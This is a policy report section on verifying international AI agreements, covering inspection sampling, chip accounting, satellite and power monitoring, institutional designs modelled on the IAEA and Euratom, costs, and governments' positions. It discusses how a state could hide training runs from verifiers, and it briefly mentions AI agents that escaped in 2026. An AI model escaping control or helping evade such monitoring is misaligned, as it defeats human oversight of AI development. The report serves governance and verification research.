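An AI agreement could reduce these difficulties by giving every party a yearly quota of short-notice inspections that need no accusation. New START, the arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases, and requesting one did not imply that the other side had broken the treaty. A quota that also covered undeclared places would be harder to negotiate, but it would let inspectors visit a suspicious warehouse without a public accusation. The quota would still depend on each party's continued consent. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty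 expired in February 2026.

### What happens after a finding

The table compares what the EU can do to a company after a finding with what the IAEA and the OPCW can do to a state.

| Stage | EU, against a company | IAEA, against a state | OPCW, against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | A board of 35 governments | A council of 41 governments, then all members |
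| First demand | Fix the breach | Fix the breach | Fix the breach, usually by a deadline |
| Penalties within its own power | Fines and market restrictions | Cutting aid, recalling supplied material, suspending membership rights | Suspending rights such as voting |
| Next step | National authorities collect the fine | Report to the UN Security Council | Refer grave cases to the UN |

North Korea shows how the IAEA's procedure can work correctly and still fail. In 1992 the agency's analysis of samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two further sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council did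 not impose sanctions until after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test.

In April 2020 the OPCW's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. That July the OPCW's Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria didn't, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended its right to vote. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 further sites might have been involved. Syria had declared fewer than 30.

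The Security Council would be an even worse last resort for AI, because the United States and China, the two leading AI states, are permanent members and could veto any measure against themselves.

The parties would therefore need to agree on responses in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually when evidence is ambiguous, starting with requests for clarification and a focused investigation. The verifier could then demand more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of the computers in question, or a partial penalty. For serious breaches, they list sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared AI benefits and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks.

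Restricting chip sales is probably the best of these. It reduces the offender's ability to continue, and suppliers can lift the restrictions when the offender complies. For the reasons given earlier, though, it would work poorly against the United States and less and less well against China. If either of those states breaks the rules, the strongest response may be for the other to stop complying too, which would also end the agreement.

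### How many data centres to inspect

Suppose a state declares 50 data centres, and two of them hide a breach, such as a forbidden training run. Inspectors visit 10 at random. The chance that both offending sites are among the 40 that they skip is:

(40 ÷ 50) × (39 ÷ 49) = 0.637

The inspectors therefore have a 36% chance of visiting at least one offending site. They would have to visit 34 of the 50 sites to raise that chance to 90%. The next table adds a harder case, in which inspectors who visit an offending site recognise the breach only half the time.

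| Sites visited | Chance of catching a breach, if inspectors always recognise it | If they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |
| 30 | 84% | 51% |
| 34 | 90% | 57% |
| 50 | 100% | 75% |

The last column may be more realistic for AI, because a hidden run looks like any other work on the same chips. Better inspections can help more than extra ones. Inspectors who always recognize a hidden run catch more in 20 visits than inspectors who recognize it only half the time catch in 34.

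Inspectors could spread the visits over time. If they chose 10 new sites at random each year, and the breach continued at the same two sites, the chance of catching it within five years would be about 90%. But a training run may take only a month, so inspectors would often arrive after it had finished and have to rely on stored logs.

Visits to declared sites have no chance of detecting a breach at an undeclared one, even if inspectors visit all 50 declared data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it. If visits have a 90% chance of detecting a breach at a declared site and other methods have a 5% chance of finding a secret site, the state will build a secret site and face a 5% chance of being caught. Past a certain point, extra visits to declared sites add almost nothing to the chance of catching a cheating state.

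### Finding what a state didn't declare

A state can hide a training run inside a declared data centre or build a secret data centre. Detecting each requires different methods, and some are much closer to ready than others.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from declared sites | Older and smuggled chips | Feasible for new chips, partial for existing ones |
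| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | Smaller or disguised sites | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Other industries look similar | Usable for large sites if utilities cooperate |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Loyalty and fear | Could start quickly |
| National intelligence | Any breach | Other states can't check it | In use |
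| Network and power monitors in data centres | Hidden runs at declared sites | Can't find secret sites | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Security features in chips | Hidden runs, and possibly misuse at secret sites | Attackers can probably defeat current versions | Probably years away |

**Chip accounting.** This method comes closest to the nuclear balance of material. A register would record every advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Suppose that a state's companies have bought 500,000 chips, and that it has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 2%, to a hidden site. If the verifier picks 150 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

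1 − 0.98^150 = 95%

The verifier can do this without knowing where the hidden site is. It has to give the state only a day or so to produce the chips, or the state could fetch them from the hidden site. The state might also claim that the missing chips had broken, so the rules should require owners to keep broken chips for collection.

As in the earlier example, 10,000 chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A 2% gap in the register could therefore hide an upper-tier training run.

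A register of new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that only three firms make the specialised memory these chips need. Existing chips are harder to trace. Of about 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but they located the buildings for only about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, and American prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips sent illegally to China.

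Large data centres are easy to recognise from above by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Their evidence for that limit is a test of one open-source program for classifying buildings, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

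Electricity records become less useful at about the same size, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night, as data centres do. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some using up to 500 megawatts.

Both methods work less well against deliberate concealment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a state could put the computers underground, pump their heat into a large body of water, or build the data centre inside a power station. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a September 2026 paper, takes up another suggestion and examines whether states could train frontier models in seabed data centres, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience building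 under water, so a state that hired one would create new witnesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively conceals its chips, the verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Some treaty proposals would need far finer detection, including one they compare that would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

**People.** Hundreds of people work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting builders and maintenance staff. An agreement could let the verifier hold regular private meetings with employees, so that no one would stand out by asking for one. Wasil and colleagues describe the US programme that pays people for reporting financial fraud, in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch.

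Whistleblowers against a state take much greater risks. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, described it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A state can also keep its project small, and it will need fewer people as AI systems do more of the engineering.

**Intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages may be the best source of leads. Baker and colleagues write that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But other member states can't check the evidence, and it may be mistaken or fabricated. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that documents supporting the American case against Iraq, which described an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, were not authentic. A verifier should accept such tips but act only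 on what its own inspectors can confirm.

**Monitors inside data centres.** These devices look for hidden runs at declared sites, so they could make up for inspectors' poor recognition in the last example. One type copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and another measures the chips' power use. The verifier then checks whether the declared work explains what the devices recorded. Baker and colleagues warn that small runs could hide within this check's margin of error, and that precise monitoring might need a device on every chip, or millions in total. Harack and colleagues think some devices of this kind could go from design to installation in several months of focused work.

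Security features inside the chips could record exactly what each chip did, or block forbidden work. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a determined state, and the attack on secure enclaves described earlier supports their doubt. Replacing the chips already in use could cost more than $100 billion.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors who live near a data centre and can enter it daily need less monitoring technology. This helps at declared sites, but not at sites the inspectors don't know about. Hidden work is even harder to find if an agreement also restricts research, which needs much less equipment than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying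 limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects.

### Whether AI states are easier to check than other states

Companies seem obviously easier to check than states. A company can't close its airspace or arrest an employee who talks, and it has profits to lose. If so, the EU's experience with OpenAI and Anthropic is little help in predicting how a verifier would fare against the US or Chinese government.

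The opposing argument is that AI has made states unusually dependent on a few private companies. A handful of developers train the leading models in very large data centres, on chips made in even fewer factories. A government that wanted a secret frontier model would probably need engineers, chips and software from these companies, and outsiders would have many chances to learn of the project through the companies' foreign employees, investors and suppliers. Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s also had foreign suppliers, but its staff didn't change employers every two years or publish their methods.

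The second argument is convincing for the largest training runs. Hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, and Koopmanschap and Barten agree, although they don't rule it out. The argument is weaker for runs of around 10^25 FLOP, which need 10,000 chips for a month. It hardly applies to a state that adapts a published model, since a few hundred chips might be enough and the state could do it without the original developer's knowledge.

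A government can also remove the advantage deliberately by bringing a laboratory under military control, stopping its staff from travelling and classifying its research. The state would then look much more like the nuclear states that inspectors have struggled with. But the change would be visible. If a leading developer suddenly stopped publishing, lost its foreign employees and cancelled its commercial products, other states would have good reason to ask for an inspection before they knew what it was building.

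Private ownership also helps more with some states than with others. American developers have customers and investors around the world, while a Chinese developer may depend mainly on domestic money and, increasingly, domestic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that a factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to hide. That doesn't help if a state runs its factories openly and refuses to let anyone count the output. An agreement that included China would therefore have to put inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and China would be unlikely to accept that unless the designers and factories supplying American developers opened their records too.

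## Building a multilateral body from the EU parts

A government founding an international verification body would have to decide how much inspection to leave to national regulators. It could leave all inspections to them, have an international body check their work, or send international inspectors directly to the developers. Each option would use different parts of the EU regime and need the consent of different governments.

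### Similar laws and mutual recognition

The loosest arrangement needs no new organisation. Each state passes its own law on advanced models, and the regulators agree to accept each other's findings. If Canada, Japan and the EU did this, a Canadian developer would file its documents with the Canadian regulator, which would test the model and send its report to the Japanese and EU regulators. They would rely on the report unless they had a specific reason to doubt it.

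The EU could supply the forms for the documentation, the Model Report and the incident reports. Article 78 of the AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. The Commission could treat a good foreign test as a reason not to run its own, though Chapter V doesn't oblige it to accept one.

Recognition takes time even between experienced regulators. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. The arrangement began to work only in 2017, after they had renegotiated it, and the American regulator did not finish assessing all the member states' authorities until July 2019.

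AI regulators have less in common to begin with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define what they regulate, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold, and Korea's threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is higher than the EU's. If a Korean company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU would put it in the upper tier, but the Korean regulator might have no safety findings to send to Brussels.

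Regulators could narrow these differences through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of national AI safety institutes. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Christoph reports that the members are developing shared testing methods and documentation standards. Most of the institutes can test models but cannot compel a developer to cooperate.

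A state could also get the EU's information without waiting for the EU to share it. In 2024 Smith and colleagues suggested that the United States require its companies to give the US government whatever they reported to the EU. This would require a US law but not a treaty.

Mutual recognition can spread one regulator's mistake to all the others. Aviation authorities around the world had relied on the American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, although the US regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before it flew again. An AI agreement would similarly need to let its members stop relying on another member's regulator. It would still give little protection against a government that deliberately hid a project, because that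 government's own regulator would write the reports.

### Certifying the regulators

An international body could check whether each state's regulator was good enough. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models. The scheme would work like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
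2. The organisation examines each state's laws and regulator, and certifies those that meet the standards.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export AI chips to them.
4. After a transition period, a state that doesn't enforce these bans loses its own certificate.

The last step, which Trager and colleagues present as an option, deals with the problem that sanctions tend to erode because each government would like the others to bear the cost. With this step, a government that quietly resumed trade would risk its own access to the other members' markets.

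The EU could provide the checklist for a good regulator, including the power to demand documents, test models and order their withdrawal. A state without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. In other states, domestic regulators would deal with the developers, so the United States would not have to give foreign inspectors access to its companies' model weights. This makes certification easier to accept than inspection, but the organisation would learn about a developer mainly through its government.

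Trager and colleagues draw on aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states supervise their airlines but leaves governments to restrict flights. In January 2014 the US aviation authority decided that India's supervision fell short of ICAO standards. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the authority restored India's rating in April 2015.

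The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks then treat customers in those countries with more caution, which makes business slower and more expensive. Pakistan was on one of the lists from 2018 to 2022 and changed its laws to get off it. Major powers can be listed too, as Russia was from 2000 to 2002. But in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Task Force suspended Russia's membership and did not put it back on a list, although Ukraine had asked for Russia to be listed.

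An import ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft, because a customs officer can see which airline a plane belongs to but can't tell whether a washing machine was designed with an uncertified model. A ban on chip exports, or on the sale of the models themselves, would be simpler.

If the United States refused to join, members would have to choose between abandoning the ban and giving up goods made with American AI. The EU's dependence on American technology makes abandoning the ban more likely. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and admit others later. The group wouldn't need American consent, but its members would still face this choice. The proposal leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence use, because Trager and colleagues expect agreement on it to take longer.

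### Regional inspectors with an international check

The EU already belongs to a two-tier system for nuclear material. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, gave the organisation its own inspectors. They are now Commission officials, like the staff of the AI Office, but have much wider powers. The treaty gives them access at all times to the places, data and people that deal with the material under inspection.

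During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, Euratom's members saw little need for a second set of inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that Western Europe would be inspecting itself. The negotiators settled on a clause that let states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA jointly. Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany did so together with Euratom, in an agreement the IAEA published as *INFCIRC/193* (1973). In its preamble, the seven states recorded that they had given common institutions legislative, executive and judicial powers that could take direct effect in national law. Euratom therefore had the legal power to carry out its commitments to the IAEA.

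Both organisations then inspected the same plants, and by 1990 they were duplicating much of each other's work. The IAEA's inspectors either watched Euratom's inspectors or worked with them in joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, gives some examples. The IAEA alone spent 450 person-days a year at one uranium fuel plant. In 1990 it took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries, and Euratom probably took at least as many, although half the total would have been enough. Each organisation was also developing its own video surveillance system.

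In April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, António Cardoso e Cunha, signed the New Partnership Approach. Under its main principle, "one job, one person", an inspector from either organisation could do a task, and quality checks allowed the other organisation to rely on the result. For example, Euratom's inspectors could install and remove sealed cameras using a device that recorded where each camera had been. Staff from both organisations then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

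The IAEA kept the right to draw its own conclusions. Blix told its board that member states would not accept an arrangement that effectively delegated the agency's work to Euratom. The practical details took longer to settle than the principle, and negotiations were still going on 19 months later (UK Parliament, 1993).

The IAEA's inspection effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, partly because two large plants had closed. Figures for single plants are better evidence of what the settlement achieved. At one German fuel plant, the IAEA's effort fell from 450 person-days a year to 65.

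For AI, the AI Office could take Euratom's place. It would collect the documents, run the tests and save the transcripts, and an international body would repeat a random sample of the tests. Suppose the Office reported 40 test results in a year and 4 of them were false, perhaps to protect a European developer. If the body repeated 10, the chance that it would pick none of the false ones is:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.30

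The body would therefore have a 70% chance of choosing at least one, or 95% if it repeated 20 tests. It would have to choose the tests itself, after the Office had reported the results. It would also need the same version of the model, so the Office would have to record the model's hash when it ran the original test.

For this role, the AI Office would need clear powers over models that nobody sells and a right to enter developers' premises. The member states would also have to agree to let an outside body see what their regulator had collected.

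The larger difficulty is that the United States and China share no regulator. Each would have to supervise its own companies, which brings back the Soviet objection about self-inspection. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, addressed this problem in 1991 by founding a joint agency, ABACC, under which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects in both countries. But the two governments had spent years improving their relations before they created ABACC, so the agency may be a result of trust more than a way to build it.

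The United States and China might instead ask to choose which sites inspectors may visit, as nuclear-weapon states do. The first agreement on those terms, between the United Kingdom, Euratom and the IAEA, took effect in August 1978, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). On similar terms, an AI body could inspect every commercial data centre in both countries without seeing the projects that each side worried about most.

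### A direct international inspectorate

The most demanding design would put international inspectors in the data centres. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit which argues that building AI far smarter than humans would probably lead to human extinction.

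| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved techniques |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Holding chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

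The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and working at 40% of that peak, deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. To reach 10^24 FLOP they would need:

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could cross the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but it could hardly complete a prohibited run. Hidden clusters working together could complete one faster, so the inspectorate would also have to find existing chips and track new ones.

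The EU could supply its methods for counting compute and some of its declaration forms, but little else. The AI Act lets a developer train with any amount of compute if it meets its duties, whereas this draft prohibits runs at a tenth of the EU's upper-tier threshold. Staff used to reviewing risk assessments would have to guard machines instead.

A technical body would run the inspections under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they would pay its regular budget. The Council would approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions would need consensus. If that rule covers challenge inspections, as the wording suggests, either country could block one on its own territory. The two countries would then depend on their own intelligence agencies to monitor each other, a practice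 the draft explicitly protects.

Scher and colleagues also have to account for improving algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could, after three years, produce a model as capable as one that had once taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The technical body's director could therefore lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to agree. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, which would mean monitoring and interviewing thousands of researchers.

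That is the most troubling part, because a government could use the same machinery to control scientists for other reasons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think that a few people controlling a superintelligence would be worse. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would be so dangerous, have much less reason to accept that risk. The draft also assumes that nobody has yet trained a model dangerous enough to need controls on its use. That assumption is weaker since agents escaped in 2026.

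Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### Staff and money

The AI Office is smaller than any of these designs would need, though its exact size is unclear. The New Indian Express reported about 125 staff in October 2026, which matches the "more than 125" on the European Commission's page. But according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament earlier that year that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. The lower figure may be older.

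Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The shortfall is larger than the 20 or 35 people found by comparing this figure with the Office's total staff, because that total includes people who promote European AI and support national authorities. If only the safety unit supervised models, the shortfall would be almost 120, but other units do some of this work.

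Recruitment is hard too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the Office's staff had left that year for the British AI Security Institute. The British institute started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million.

The two established inspectorates, the IAEA's safeguards department and the OPCW, are larger. The safeguards department has had roughly 850 to 900 staff and contractors in recent years, with a regular budget of somewhat more than €150 million a year. The OPCW has about 500 staff and a budget of a little over €80 million. Both spend around €170,000 per person, including equipment and travel.

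To estimate what a verifier of 20 AI developers would need, we assume that each developer releases three upper-tier models a year and that one employee works 44 weeks a year.

| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and incident reports | 2 people for each developer | 40 |
| Testing 60 models | 6 people for 6 weeks on each | 49 |
| Investigating suspected breaches | 4 full-time cases with 5 people each | 20 |
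| Visiting 100 data centres twice a year | 8 person-weeks for each visit | 36 |
| Management, security, legal work and translation | 40% of the staff above | 58 |
| Total | | 203 |

Without the data-centre visits, which the AI Office doesn't make, the total would be about 153. That is close to Pour Demain's 160, but partly by luck, because all the assumptions are guesses. If each developer released six models a year, the total with visits would rise from 203 to about 272.

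An inspectorate like the one Scher and colleagues propose would be far bigger if it kept people on site all the time. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, so two posts at each of 100 data centres would need 1,000 inspectors, or 1,400 people with support staff. Adding the staff who handle documents, tests and investigations brings the total to about 1,550, well above the number of IAEA safeguards staff.

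At €170,000 per person, the body with 203 staff would cost about €35 million a year. Testing could cost more than that. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 failed attempts at each task, as in the earlier example. Suppose each attempt costs €50 in computing and the testers set 20 tasks for each of the 60 models:

300 × €50 × 20 × 60 = €18 million

Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take ten times as many attempts and cost €180 million, more than the IAEA's regular safeguards budget. The founders would need to decide how much certainty they want before setting a budget. They could save a great deal of money by reserving the strictest tests for a few abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons.

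Charging developers a fee could reduce the cost to governments, since €50 million a year is small next to the largest developers' revenue. But a body that depended on fees from a few companies might hesitate to penalise them. Contributions from states have a similar weakness, because a large contributor can withhold payment, as the United States has often done at the UN.

### What governments had accepted by December 2026

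President Trump's stated position excludes most of these designs, including certification, a two-tier system and an international inspectorate. He said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Trump administration has accepted more limited steps. In September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, but the auditors' reports could still be useful to foreign regulators if the companies agreed to share them.

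The United States and China also agreed that month to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before travelling to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims were to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, avoid misunderstandings, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The EU's incident form would suit such a channel, and both governments could use the form without adopting EU law.

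After the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that the promise appeared in no written statement. A verifier could not check it without a definition of which decisions it covers and how humans must take part.

China has been more open in public to a new organisation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai, and it generally wants the UN to have the main role in governing AI. It might therefore join a body that set standards, or even one that certified regulators, if it had a large say in the rules. But it has given no public sign that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

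The EU's stated plans, including von der Leyen's offer to work with like-minded countries on testing, fit mutual recognition best. *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (The News International, 2026) reports that her planned talks with the laboratories are meant to support the industry's own efforts to slow development. The talks can therefore produce company promises but not duties for states. Benifei wants the EU to work with middle powers such as Canada and to build a publicly funded AI research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

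The Commission has not proposed an international inspectorate, and a spokesperson told reporters in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards, Soares reported. EU leaders first discussed AI in depth in Dublin in November and will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

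In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect anything. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council in September 2026, but the briefing created no obligations.

The next table compares these positions with the four designs. A design is marked "possible" if a government's public statements don't rule it out, even if that government hasn't agreed to it.

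| Design | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Shared testing methods only | Shared testing methods only | Yes, with like-minded states |
| Certification of regulators | No | Possible, with a large say in the rules | Possible |
| Regional inspectors with an international check | No | No sign of consent | Possible, since Euratom works this way |
| Direct international inspectorate | No | No sign of consent | No proposal |

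The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea could start with mutual recognition without waiting for the United States or China. They could add the international check later by having a small joint team repeat some of each regulator's tests. But few of the leading developers have their headquarters in those places, so the team would mostly be testing models that American and Chinese companies had already chosen to sell there.
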